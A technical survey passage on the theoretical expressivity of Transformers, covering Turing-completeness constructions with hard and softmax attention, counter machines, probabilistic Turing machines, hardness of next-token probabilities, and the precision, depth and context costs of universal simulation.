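Suppose the input is a single 1 on square 1, and all other squares are blank (#). The machine starts on square 0, moves right to the first blank after the input and writes x there. It then moves back, changes the 1 to 0, moves right again and halts.

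| Step | State | Symbol read | Square | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *start* | # | 0 | # | +1 |
| 1 | *read* | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | *read* | # | 2 | x | −1 |
| 3 | *back* | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | *done* | x | 2 | | |

The state and the symbol read are in the output vectors. The decoder recomputes the other three columns each time.

For step 2, the moves so far are +1 and +1, so the second layer returns 2/2 and the tape head is on square 2. Steps 0 and 1 score −1.083 and −0.271. The latest step has the highest score, which means the head has not visited square 2 before, so the square is blank.

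For step 3, the average move is 1/3, so the tape head is back on square 1. The scores of steps 0, 1 and 2 are −0.370, −0.009 and −0.107. Step 1 has the highest score, so the decoder copies the symbol 1 that the machine wrote at that step.

For step 4, the average is 2/4, which puts the tape head on square 2. The four scores are −0.521, −0.130, −0.002 and −0.064, so the decoder copies the x from step 2. If the machine had continued and returned to square 1, steps 1 and 3 would both have matched. Step 3 is later, so the decoder would have copied the 0 rather than the 1 it replaced.

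This design needs the position numbers. Pérez and colleagues proved that without them the network's output depends only on the proportion of each symbol in the input. It would therefore give the same output for aabb and aaabbb, although only the first has an even number of a's.

### A tape inside a number

*On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal, 2020) replaced the search through past steps with a method from Siegelmann and Sontag's 1992 proof that a recurrent neural network can run any Turing machine if its numbers have unlimited precision. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single hidden vector after each. Siegelmann and Sontag treated the tape as two stacks, one on each side of the tape head, and stored each stack in one number.

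Pérez and colleagues describe the code. It uses base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The stack 101 becomes

$$\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{3}{64} = \tfrac{55}{64}.$$

To read the top bit of a stack $x$, the network computes $4x - 2$ and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. For the stack 101, $4x - 2$ is about 1.44, which clips to 1. A stack with 0 on top is always below 1/2, so the result would be 0. To remove the top bit of 101, the network computes $4x - 3 = 7/16$, which is the code for the remaining stack 01. The base-4 code leaves a gap between stacks with different top bits. Ordinary binary fractions would work less well, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… can be arbitrarily close although their first digits differ.

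In the decoder of Bhattamishra and colleagues, each output vector contains the recurrent network's whole hidden vector. The MLP performs the recurrent update and attention only fetches the next input symbol, so one encoder layer and one decoder layer are enough. However, the output vectors must be able to hold a tape of any length, so they can't come from a finite vocabulary, whereas a language model that writes text must choose its outputs from one.

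Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that the network doesn't need position embeddings if each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. The network then tracks each symbol's share of the input so far, and only the newest symbol's share rises. If the input is a start marker followed by 1, 0, 1, the share of 1s goes from 1/2 to 1/3 and back to 1/2, while the share of 0s goes from 0 to 1/3 to 1/4. The network can therefore recover the input in order from these changes. Pérez and colleagues had left open whether residual connections are necessary, and Bhattamishra and colleagues found that one kind is.

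### Decoders without an encoder

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) returned to a finite vocabulary and removed the encoder, so the input and the record of the run are in one sequence, as in a chatbot. Each token in the record gives the state the machine enters in one step, along with the symbol it writes and the move it makes on each tape. In the example, the token for step 2 would be "enter *back*, write x, move left". After the machine halts, the decoder writes out the result, one token per symbol.

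Layer normalisation makes it impossible to carry a growing position number such as $i$ through the network, so Merrill and Sabharwal avoid position embeddings. An attention head that averages a value of 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else returns $1/i$, and another returns $h/i$, where $h$ is the number of the tape head's square. The decoder puts these two values in a vector with their negatives, $-h/i$ and $-1/i$, so the entries average to zero and layer normalisation's subtraction of the average has no effect. Its rescaling cancels the factor $1/i$, as in Qiu and colleagues' decoder. Two of the resulting vectors have a dot product of 1 if they stand for the same square and less than 1 otherwise. Ordinary dot-product attention can therefore find earlier visits to a square, and a second vector of the same type makes it select the latest one.

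The attention head also copies the vector of the square it found. If this differs from the vector of the square it was looking for, the machine has never written on that square, so it is blank.

The proof makes two small changes to the standard architecture. First, layer normalisation can act on a chosen part of the vector, because the other entries would otherwise disrupt the cancellation. Second, a position cannot attend to itself. Its own square always matches and is the latest match, so every search would return the current position, even though the machine hasn't yet written to that square in that step.

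### Why softmax attention was harder

All these constructions use hard attention. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) includes a result for hard attention that selects a single position, so the averages are not necessary. But the search through earlier steps needs an attention head that picks out one step exactly.

With softmax attention, the last step of the example goes wrong. The scores −0.521, −0.130, −0.002 and −0.064 become weights of 0.17, 0.26, 0.29 and 0.28. The decoder should read x from step 2, but it gets a blend in which the 0 from step 3 has almost as much weight as the x.

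Multiplying the scores by a large constant fixes this example, but no constant is large enough for every run. By step 1,000, the scores of the right step and the step just before the lookup differ by only about a millionth. Merrill and Sabharwal's vectors have the same problem. The dot product of the vectors for squares 1,000 and 1,001 is only about $5 \times 10^{-13}$ less than 1, and the gap keeps shrinking as the tape gets longer. Brösamle and Eckstein later recovered the tape head's position with softmax attention and low precision, but they fixed a maximum number of steps in advance and let the network grow slowly with that maximum.

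### Counting in place of searching

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) first proved that Transformers with softmax attention and chain of thought are Turing-complete. The proof avoids the search by simulating a different kind of machine.

A counter machine has a finite set of states and a few counters, each of which holds a whole number. In each step it checks which counters are zero, adds fixed amounts to the counters and changes state. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can compute everything that Turing machines can. A counter can represent a stack of bits, because putting a bit on the stack means doubling the number and adding 0 or 1. To double the number in counter A, the machine repeatedly subtracts 1 from A and adds 2 to counter B, which starts at 0, until A reaches 0. This is very slow, but universality doesn't depend on speed.

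The decoder writes one token for each step, and the token names the transition that the machine has just made. The last token therefore determines the current state. The value of a counter is

$$\text{initial value} + \sum_{\tau}\ (\text{change that } \tau \text{ makes}) \times (\text{number of } \tau \text{ tokens so far}),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the machine's transitions. The order of the tokens makes no difference to this sum, so the decoder never has to find a particular earlier step. It only has to count.

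Softmax attention is good at counting because equal scores give exactly equal weights at any context length. A head that gives every token the same score, with value 1 at each $\tau$ token and 0 elsewhere, therefore outputs the exact fraction of $\tau$ tokens in the context. To check whether a counter is zero, the MLP combines these fractions and tests the sign of the result.

For example, Jiang and colleagues use a counter machine that decides whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's. One counter starts at the number of a's. If it is positive, the machine subtracts 2, and if it is zero, the machine accepts. For the input aba, the counter starts at 2, so the decoder writes a "subtract 2" token. The counter is then $2 - 2 \times 1 = 0$, so the next token is "accept". For abaa, the decoder writes "subtract 2" twice, which takes the counter from 3 to 1 to −1. No rule applies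 to a negative counter, so the decoder stops without accepting. Networks that can only count in this way can't decide parity without the intermediate tokens.

The zero test requires another idealisation. After $i$ tokens, a counter value of 1 appears as $1/i$, so a ReLU unit with a fixed slope can't clearly distinguish it from 0 as $i$ grows. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow MLP units whose output jumps from 0 to 1. For any fixed length, steep enough ReLU units can replace them.

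For every Turing machine whose inputs use a single letter, some softmax decoder of this kind accepts the same inputs, whatever their length. For example, one such decoder accepts a string of a's exactly when its length is prime. The result extends to languages in which the order of the letters doesn't matter, and to those in which all the a's come first, then all the b's, and so on.

### Palindromes and relative positions

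Counting is not enough when the order of the letters can vary freely. Jiang and colleagues proved that if one of their counting decoders recognises a language, then for every $n$, a finite automaton (a machine with states but no tape) with polynomially many states in $n$ recognises the language's strings of up to $n$ symbols. This is because the first $k$ symbols influence later tokens only through a few counts, which together contain only about $\log k$ bits.

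Palindromes need far more states. To recognize palindromes of 60 binary symbols, an automaton must be in a different state after each possible first half, because each one requires a different second half. There are $2^{30}$ possible first halves, so it needs more than a billion states.

Jiang and colleagues solved this by giving the decoder relative position information. For each position $j$, a fixed relation marks certain earlier positions, which get a bonus in the attention score. The marks depend on the binary form of $j$. Everything up to and including the first 0 is dropped, and the places of the 1s in what remains, counted from the left, are the positions to mark. For example, 107 is 1101011 in binary, which leaves 1011, so position 107 marks positions 1, 3 and 4.

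The decoder uses these marks to turn the input into numbers. In the input aba, the a's are at positions 1 and 3, which gives the pattern 101. The decoder writes filler tokens until the last position marks exactly the positions of the a's, which it can check by counting. This happens when the sequence has 21 tokens, because 21 is 10101 in binary. The decoder then writes a special marker. For the b's, whose pattern is 010, it writes more fillers until the sequence has 50 tokens (110010 in binary), then a second marker. The markers' positions encode the string as the numbers 21 and 50, which the decoder can recover by counting the tokens before each marker. It starts the counter machine with these values.

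The parity machine described above can now check whether a string over a and b ends in b, a property that depends on the order of the letters. A string ends in b exactly when its first number is even. For aba that number is 21, which is odd, so the machine correctly rejects the string. With a suitable counter machine, the same method works for any language that a Turing machine can recognise, including palindromes.

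In this version the softmax has to separate marked from unmarked positions, so Jiang and colleagues multiply all scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the sequence length. As in the compiled encoder, logarithmic scaling is enough because the gap between marked and unmarked scores doesn't shrink as the sequence grows.

The relation is the same for every machine, so it can't encode the answers to a particular problem. It is still an unusual form of position information because it depends on the binary digits of the later position, whereas the additive schemes from practical models that Jiang and colleagues review depend only on the distance between two positions. The number of tokens also grows exponentially with the length of the string, so a string of 40 symbols needs more than two trillion tokens before the simulation can begin. Jiang and colleagues proved that an idealised training procedure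 would find such decoders, but for strings in general the construction shows only that the simulation is possible, not that it is practical.

### Rereading and overwriting

An encoder can overwrite any square, so when the example machine changes the 1 on square 1 to 0, later layers read the 0 directly. A decoder can't overwrite the 1, because the vectors at earlier positions depend only on the tokens up to that point. The token that records the 1 stays in the context, and the decoder has to find the newer token that records the 0. The decoder can therefore reread the whole history of the run, whereas the encoder can reread only what is still on the tape. The decoder's context grows with the number of steps, and the encoder's with the number of squares.

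Shaw and colleagues' mapping from programs to weights doesn't carry over directly to decoders. To handle left moves, the encoder needs a head that attends one square to the right, and a decoder's mask rules this out. Squares to the left of the tape head also couldn't attend to the symbol under it, so their copies of the machine's state would soon be out of date.

The program tape and the input tape don't cause this problem, since the machine never writes on them and a decoder can look back at the prompt embeddings at any time. The work tape and the output tapes would have to be stored as a log of changes. Shaw and colleagues consider these tape updates the main difficulty, and they suggest building on the constructions of Pérez and colleagues and of Merrill and Sabharwal, or on Li and Wang's, which uses the context as a queue. The resulting network's description would not get longer as the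 running time grows, and its layers would not need to share weights. Qiu and colleagues' decoder already runs a program from its prompt while keeping a log of the tape in its chain of thought, so the obstacle is probably technical.

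## Distributions over whole strings

A text can have any length, so a model of whole texts cannot have one logit for each of them. A decoder assigns probabilities to texts one token at a time, and each step needs only a distribution over a finite vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (2026) derives the chain rule that joins the steps: the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The vocabulary also contains an end-of-string token, EOS, and generation stops when the decoder produces it. For a text $y = y_1 \dots y_n$,

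$$p(y) = p(\text{EOS} \mid y)\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1}).$$

If a decoder gives a, b and EOS the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after every prefix, the string ab has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. The encoder of Shaw and colleagues can also compute these factors if it runs again on each prefix.

### Texts that never end

The probabilities at each step add up to 1, but the probabilities of all finite texts may add up to less, because the decoder may go on writing forever. Suppose it can write only a's, and after $k$ of them it stops with probability $1/(k+2)^2$, which is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. The probability that it never stops is

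$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac12,$$

so the finite texts share only the other half. If it stopped with probability 1/4 every time, the product would shrink to 0 and the finite texts would have a total probability of 1.

A semimeasure assigns every string a probability, with a total of at most 1. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete et al., 2024) defines a language model as a semimeasure and calls it tight if the total is exactly 1. The softmax does not guarantee tightness, even though it never gives EOS a probability of 0. In the example, the logit of $a$ only has to exceed that of EOS by $\ln((k+2)^2 - 1)$, which grows very slowly with $k$. A single compiled encoder would always give a tight model. It reads a bounded prefix of its input, so it has finitely many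 output distributions, and the probability of EOS can't fall below its smallest value among them.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) point out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that when the finite texts have total probability below 1, the factors in the chain rule do not give the correct conditional probabilities for those texts. The example decoder stops immediately with probability 1/4, but given that its text ends, the text is empty with probability 1/2.

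### Decoders without hidden steps

Most theorems about what Transformers can express concern recognisers, which read a complete string and accept or reject it. Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, examined which of these results still hold when a decoder generates strings probabilistically. Their decoders have no chain of thought and no position embeddings, and each attention head copies from the single position with the highest score, or the latest such position if there is a tie.

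The final vector of such a network can take only finitely many values, so if the network read a complete string and output its probability in one step, it could produce only finitely many different probabilities. It could not give a string of $n$ a's the probability $2^{-(n+1)}$ for every $n$. The same network can represent this distribution as a decoder by giving a and EOS a probability of 1/2 each at every step, because the probabilities are multiplied outside the network, using the chain rule.

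Yang and colleagues proved that these decoders represent exactly the distributions of counter-free deterministic automata. An automaton is counter-free if there is some $k$ such that reading any string $k$ times in a row always leaves it in the same state as reading it $k+1$ times. The parity automaton is not counter-free because every 1 switches its state, so none of these decoders can generate exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s.

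Softmax attention with fixed precision is weaker. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that it is as expressive as hard attention that averages over ties, and strictly less expressive than hard attention that selects one position. Generating texts can be easier than recognising them. According to Yang and colleagues, a fixed-precision softmax decoder can mark exactly the permitted next tokens for the texts ab, abab, ababab and so on, since the last token determines what may follow, but no such network can tell these texts from all others. For aab, aabaab and so on, even the decoder fails, because after an a it would need to know whether that a was the first or second in its pair.

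### Turing machines that choose at random

Hidden steps remove these limits. The usual way to show this is to prove that decoders are Turing-complete, but Nowak and colleagues argue that this is a category error, because a Turing machine decides whether a string belongs to a language, while a language model assigns probabilities to strings. They instead compare decoders with probabilistic Turing machines, in which several rules can apply to the same state and symbol. The machine picks one of these rules at random, with rational probabilities that add up to 1. A rule may also write a symbol on a separate output tape. The probability of a string is the probability that the machine halts with that string on its output tape. Since the machine may run forever, these probabilities can add up to less than 1, so they form a semimeasure.

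A second mismatch is that a decoder imitating a machine also writes tokens for states and head moves, so its distribution is over a different set of strings from the machine's. Nowak and colleagues handle this with *regular reducibility*. One language model is regularly reducible to another if a finite-state transducer, a machine with finitely many states that reads one string and writes another, turns the first model's texts into the second's, with the second's probabilities. For chain of thought, a transducer with a single state is enough. Each token is an output symbol, a working symbol or a pair of the two, and the transducer deletes the working symbols. The transducer has no tape, so it cannot do the hard part of the computation itself.

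Suppose an automaton picks one of two coins at random and then tosses it repeatedly, writing H or T each time. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.1. Given only the tosses so far, the probability that the next is H depends on how many more heads than tails there have been, and it takes infinitely many values. No deterministic finite automaton can reproduce them all, and neither can a fixed-precision network that writes only H and T. A decoder with hidden steps can write the coin's name first and attach it to every toss. The previous token then determines the next distribution, so the network doesn't need attention. Nowak and colleagues proved that this method works with constant precision for every probabilistic finite automaton.

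Their main theorem extends this to every probabilistic Turing machine. The construction follows the deterministic simulation of Pérez and colleagues, except that at each step the decoder outputs the weights of all the rules that apply instead of only the one correct token. Sampling a token then picks a rule, and the token records the choice for later steps. Conversely, for every rational-valued Transformer with chain of thought, some probabilistic Turing machine gives the same probabilities to the final strings.

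### Adding up hidden paths

A reader who sees only HH cannot tell which coin produced it. Leaving aside the probability of stopping, which is the same for both coins, the two hidden paths give

$$\underbrace{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9}_{\text{coin A}} + \underbrace{0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1}_{\text{coin B}} = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41.$$

In general, if $\phi$ is the function that deletes the working symbols, the probability of an answer $y$ is the sum over all texts that reduce to it:

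$$p_{\text{answer}}(y) = \sum_{x:\ \phi(x) = y} p(x).$$

The decoder never calculates this sum. In a run that uses coin B, the probabilities of its tokens multiply to 0.005, which is 82 times smaller than the probability of HH, 0.41. Ten thousand runs would estimate 0.41 to within about 0.005, but they would probably not produce an answer with a probability of one in a million.

The compiled encoder of Shaw and colleagues has to compute the probability as a number because it outputs logits. A program for it could add the two products and then write a fraction close to $\ln(0.41/0.59)$. If the hidden text contains 40 independent yes-or-no choices, there are more than a trillion paths, and a program that added their probabilities one by one would need at least that many layers. A decoder would need only 40 tokens to sample one path.

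Some sums have shortcuts, as the coin example does, but others probably don't. For example, suppose a decoder is given $n$ people, $n$ jobs and a table showing who can do which job. It randomly assigns one job to each person in its hidden text, then answers "yes" if everyone can do their job. The probability of "yes" is the number of workable assignments divided by $n!$. The number of workable assignments is the *permanent* of the table, written with 0s and 1s. Valiant showed that computing it is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 established that the permanent can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. But ordinary programs can also work on the individual bits of numbers, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that a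 polynomial-time method for #P functions remains possible.

If the hidden text has no length limit, the sum can have infinitely many terms and may be impossible to compute. A decoder can toss a fair coin for each program bit, run a universal prefix Turing machine on those bits, and output 1 if the machine halts. The text 1 then has probability $\Omega$, Chaitin's constant, which is uncomputable even though every weight in the simulated machine is rational. Nowak and colleagues call such semimeasures *enumerable*, meaning that a program can approach each probability from below by adding up the probabilities of more and more hidden texts, but may have no way to bound the remaining error.

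This obstacle disappears if the decoder stops with probability 1 on every prompt. A program can then add up the probabilities of hidden texts until the total reaches 0.999. At that point, each answer's probability is off by at most 0.001. For a finite set of answers, an encoder with enough layers can therefore approximate the decoder's distribution on all prompts up to a given length.

Some questions about a decoder's distribution are hard to answer even when it has no hidden steps. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text of a given length ends in "love", which requires summing over every possible beginning. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) defines models with rational next-token probabilities that can be computed exactly in polynomial time, and points out that conditioning on a property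 of the complete text can still be hard. Finding the most probable text is a separate problem, because choosing the most probable token at each step can miss it. Suppose the first token is a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. If two equally likely texts continue a and only one continues b, the most probable text starts with b, with probability 0.4 against 0.3 for each text that starts with a.

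### Exact fractions and zeros

The coin's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are rational, and a softmax with rational logits cannot produce them, as the section on encoders showed. Nowak and colleagues use sparsemax instead, which returns the point closest to the scores among all probability distributions:

$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \underset{z}{\arg\min}\ \lVert z - s \rVert^2, \qquad z_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i z_i = 1.$$

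This means subtracting the same amount from every score and replacing negative results with 0, with the amount chosen so that the total is 1. Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.7 and 0.3, and scores of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0. Scores that already form a distribution don't change. The network can therefore copy the machine's rule weights into its last vector, and rules that don't apply get a probability of exactly 0.

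Nowak and colleagues state that their results extend to the softmax if the network can compute logarithms and use infinite values. For example, the softmax of $\ln 0.9$ and $\ln 0.1$ is 0.9 and 0.1, and a logit of $-\infty$ gives a probability of 0. The logits are then no longer always rational, and the encoder theorem relies on rational logits.

With finite logits, the small chance of a wrong token adds up over a long hidden text. If the wrong token's logit is always 14 below the right token's, the decoder makes at least one error in a million steps with probability 0.56. One remedy is to increase the gap with the step number $k$, as $14 + 2\ln k$. The chance of an error at step $k$ is then at most $e^{-14}/k^2$, and these chances sum to less than 0.0000014 over a run of any length.

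### How much precision the decoder needs

For Turing machines, the construction needs precision that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, because it uses the position numbers of Pérez and colleagues. Nowak and colleagues call the precision unbounded because they measure it against the length of the final string, and no function of that length limits the number of steps. For example, a machine can work for a million steps before it writes its first symbol, and the decoder then needs about 20 bits just for the step number, although the string has length 1. The recurrent networks of Nowak and colleagues need far more precision, because they store a stack in a single number and use another digit for each entry. The Transformer construction leaves out layer normalisation for simplicity.

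### When the next token is hard to compute

So far we have derived the distribution over texts from next-token probabilities, but we can also start with the distribution and compute the next-token probabilities from it. The probability that 1 follows a prefix is the total probability of all texts that start with the prefix and then a 1, divided by the total probability of all texts that start with the prefix. Both sums can have exponentially many terms.

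Lin and colleagues constructed a distribution for which computing this sum is a known hard problem. A text of length $n$ has weight $(1/3)^{n+1}$ if it consists of a logical formula, written in bits, followed by an assignment of 0s and 1s to its variables that makes the formula true. All other texts have weight 0. The weight of a text is easy to compute because it only requires checking the assignment. All satisfying assignments of a given formula have the same length, so they are equally likely to follow it.

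Now take any formula $F$ with $j$ variables and form $F' = \neg A \lor F$, where $A$ is a new variable that comes first in the assignment. $F'$ is true whenever $A = 0$, whatever the other variables are. When $A = 1$, it is true only if $F$ is. If $F$ has $N$ satisfying assignments, then

$$p(1 \mid F') = \frac{N}{2^j + N},$$

which is above 0 exactly when $F$ is satisfiable. For the satisfiable formula $F = B$, the probability is 1/3, and for $F = B \land \neg B$ it is 0. A model that could compute this next-token probability could therefore solve satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem.

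The result is consistent with universality because a program can try every assignment. For any length limit, a compiled encoder can therefore approximate these probabilities, though its number of layers grows exponentially. Lin and colleagues considered models whose parameters and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the text, even if the parameters come from unlimited training or an oracle. If such models cannot solve satisfiability, none of them gives positive probability to exactly the right texts. Under the same assumption, they also cannot approximate the next-token probabilities to within any constant factor. For a related distribution, they cannot do so even when every text has a positive probability.

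Hidden text gets around the problem of support. A decoder can write a random assignment in its hidden text, then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. This gives every satisfiable formula a positive probability and every other formula probability 0, and each run is quick. Calculating the probability of a given formula is hard because it means summing over all assignments. Lin and colleagues found that hidden text adds nothing if it comes after the visible text.

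*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes the same point with texts of the form "The prime factors of m are …". One can sample a complete text by picking two random primes, multiplying them and writing the product first. A decoder that writes the product first without hidden steps must then factor it. If no efficient method for factoring exists, every efficient decoder of this kind has a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the true distribution once the numbers are long enough. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves a more general result. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, then for some efficiently sampleable distributions the excess loss of every efficient next-token predictor grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

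### The unproved assumption

Lin and colleagues' limits depend on the assumption NP ⊄ P/poly, which means that polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, even with a polynomial amount of helpful advice for each input length. The advice corresponds to trained weights. Most complexity theorists believe the assumption, because without it the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Nobody has proved it, and a proof would also establish P ≠ NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that readers should not expect AI to settle it soon.

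OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 brought the upper bound down without touching the assumption. The new algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas made of clauses of a fixed maximum size, and it also counts their solutions, so it can compute $p(1 \mid F')$ for such formulas. Its running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is

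$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\, 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses. This is less than exponential but far more than polynomial, and Lin and colleagues' theorems rule out only polynomial growth.

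## What universality costs in depth, width, precision and context

For longer computations, the universal encoder construction needs more layers, and the universal decoder constructions generate more tokens. Several of them also need more bits for every number they store.

Let $t$ be the number of steps a Turing machine takes on a given input and $s$ the number of tape squares it uses. Some of the resources a Transformer needs to simulate the machine depend on $t$ and $s$, while others depend on limits the designer fixes in advance, $\hat t$ for steps and $\hat s$ for squares. For example, a decoder built for runs of up to a billion steps writes only about 100 tokens on an input that takes 100 steps, but its arithmetic still has to handle 30-bit position numbers. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that earlier papers sometimes overlooked this distinction.

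### The bill for each construction

The table below combines Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison with the encoder and with Qiu and colleagues' prompted decoder, and adds some constructions not yet discussed. Li and Wang, in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), keep the tape in the context window, and their sequel, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), does so with fewer tokens. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) built a decoder that evaluates Boolean circuits. Wei, Chen and Ma (2022) built an encoder-decoder that feeds its final vectors back in without turning them into tokens. PENCIL (2025) is a decoder that erases parts of its chain of thought.

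The entries omit constant factors. "Fixed" means the quantity may depend on the machine but not on how long it runs, and $n$ is the input length.

| Construction | Layers | Width | Bits per number | Tokens generated | Context | Weights | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues (encoder) | $R_t + 2$ | fixed | fixed for weights, $\log R_t$ for counts | none | $R_s + n$ | $R_s$ | hard, as a limit |
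| Pérez and colleagues | fixed | fixed | $\log \hat t$ | $t$ | $t$ | fixed | hard |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | fixed | fixed | $\hat s$ | $t$ | $t$ | fixed | hard |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | fixed | fixed | $\log \hat t$ | $t$ | $t$ | fixed | hard |
| Qiu and colleagues | fixed | fixed | $\log \hat t$ | $t \log t$ | $t \log t$ | fixed | hard |
| Jiang and colleagues | fixed | fixed | $\hat t$ | exponential in $t$ | exponential in $t$ | fixed | softmax |
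| Circuit decoder | fixed | $\log \hat t$ | fixed | $t \log t$ | $t \log t$ | $\hat t (\log \hat t)^2$ | softmax with rounding |
| Wei, Chen and Ma | $\log \hat t$ | $\log \hat t$ | $\log\log \hat t$ | $\hat t$ | $\hat t$ | $(\log \hat t)^3$ | hard |
| Li and Wang, one queue | fixed | fixed | fixed | $t \hat s$ | $\hat s$ | fixed | hard |
| Li and Wang, several queues | fixed | fixed | fixed | $t \hat s^{c}$, for any chosen $c > 0$ | $\hat s$ | fixed | hard |
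| PENCIL | fixed | fixed | $\log \hat s$ | $t$ | $s$ | fixed | hard |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | $\log \hat t$ | $\log \hat t$ | $\log\log \hat t$ | $t$ | $t$ | $(\log \hat t)^3$ | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | $\log \hat s$ | $\log \hat s$ | $\log\log \hat s$ | $t$ | $s$ | $(\log \hat s)^3$ | softmax |

The encoder's depth grows with the length of the run, so a run of a million steps takes 1,000,002 layers, all with the same weights. Only the prompt embeddings increase in number as the bounds rise, so in a large enough encoder they hold nearly all the weights. Shaw and colleagues note that this is quite different from how people usually scale Transformers. $R_s$ limits both program length and working memory, though they suggest that separate bounds would be possible. The counts that produce the logits can reach about $R_t$, so the precision column contains a logarithm.

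In the circuit decoder, the position embeddings encode the circuit, so the network has more weights than the computation has steps. Its softmax also relies on rounding to make nearly hard attention weights exactly hard. Brösamle and Eckstein observe that such a network can fail if the precision is too high.

Several of these trade-offs have a common cause. If an attention head must find any one of $\hat t$ earlier tokens by its position, its query needs about $\hat t$ possible values, which requires $\log_2 \hat t$ bits. Merrill and Sabharwal put these bits into a few very precise numbers, while Brösamle and Eckstein spread them over many imprecise ones. Li and Wang's heads always look back the same distance, so their queries don't need these bits.

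### Where logarithmic precision runs out

Logarithmic precision can still require many bits because of the constant factor. Merrill and Sabharwal's vectors for squares $i$ and $i+1$ have a dot product only about $1/(2i^4)$ below 1, so telling them apart takes about $4\log_2 i$ bits. Since $\log_2$ of a million is about 20, a tape of a million squares needs about 80 bits, and each doubling of the tape adds four more.

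Brösamle and Eckstein worked out what happens when standard number formats round these vectors. In each format below, a lookup for the square in the last column returns the previous square instead.

| Format | Bits for the fraction | Square at which the lookup fails |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 7 |
| 16-bit | 10 | 8 |
| 32-bit | 23 | 61 |
| 64-bit | 52 | 7,875 |

The theorem still holds because it allows the precision to grow. But a language model running in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, could not use this method even on a tape of ten squares.

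### The context window as a tape

A decoder with a context window of length $s$ computes its next token from only the last $s$ tokens. Each new token pushes the oldest one out, so the window behaves like a queue. Li and Wang used this to simulate a Post machine, which has a finite set of states and a queue in place of a tape. In each step, the machine reads and removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds a symbol at the back.

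A Post machine can imitate a Turing machine by storing the tape in a circle, with the square under the tape head at the front. Suppose the tape is abcd and the head is on b, so the queue is b, c, d, a. To write x and move right, the machine removes b and adds x, which gives c, d, a, x. The head is now on c, and the tape is axcd. To write x and move left, a must be at the front, so the machine also moves c and d to the back, which gives a, x, c, d. With $s$ squares, a left move takes about $s$ steps, which is where the factor $\hat s$ in the table comes from.

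Li and Wang's decoder has one layer and one attention head. Each token is a pair of a symbol and a state. They pad the input with blanks until it fills the window, so the queue always has the same length. Position information gives the oldest token in the window a score of 2, the newest a score of 1 and all others 0. Hard attention therefore copies the symbol from the oldest token. The newest token supplies the state, and the MLP applies the transition function to produce the next pair. The number of layers, the number of heads and the scores do not grow with the input.

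A longer input changes only the distance at which the position information contributes a score of 2. Brösamle and Eckstein don't regard the construction as fully uniform because the designer has to know the space limit and build it into a non-standard position encoding. The objection is fair, but the change follows an explicit formula and adds no weights.

The construction also leads to an exact characterisation. For every non-decreasing $s(n) \ge n$,

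$$\text{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \text{SPACE}[s(n)].$$

A Transformer of constant size and precision, with a window of length proportional to $s(n)$ and no limit on the number of tokens it writes, can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with tape space proportional to $s(n)$. The window can simulate the tape by acting as a queue. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the Transformer by keeping the tokens in the window on its tape, calculating the next token in a similar amount of extra space, erasing its working and repeating.

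Earlier proofs suggested that the context must grow with the running time, which can be far longer than the tape. A machine that counts through all 40-bit numbers uses about 40 squares but takes more than a trillion steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's decoder would need a context of more than a trillion tokens, whereas Li and Wang's needs a window of about 40 tokens. Li and Wang also cite a 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams that any multi-tape machine running for $t$ steps can be simulated in space proportional to $\sqrt{t \log t}$. Together with the equality, this means a window of that length is always enough, although the simulation may take many more steps.

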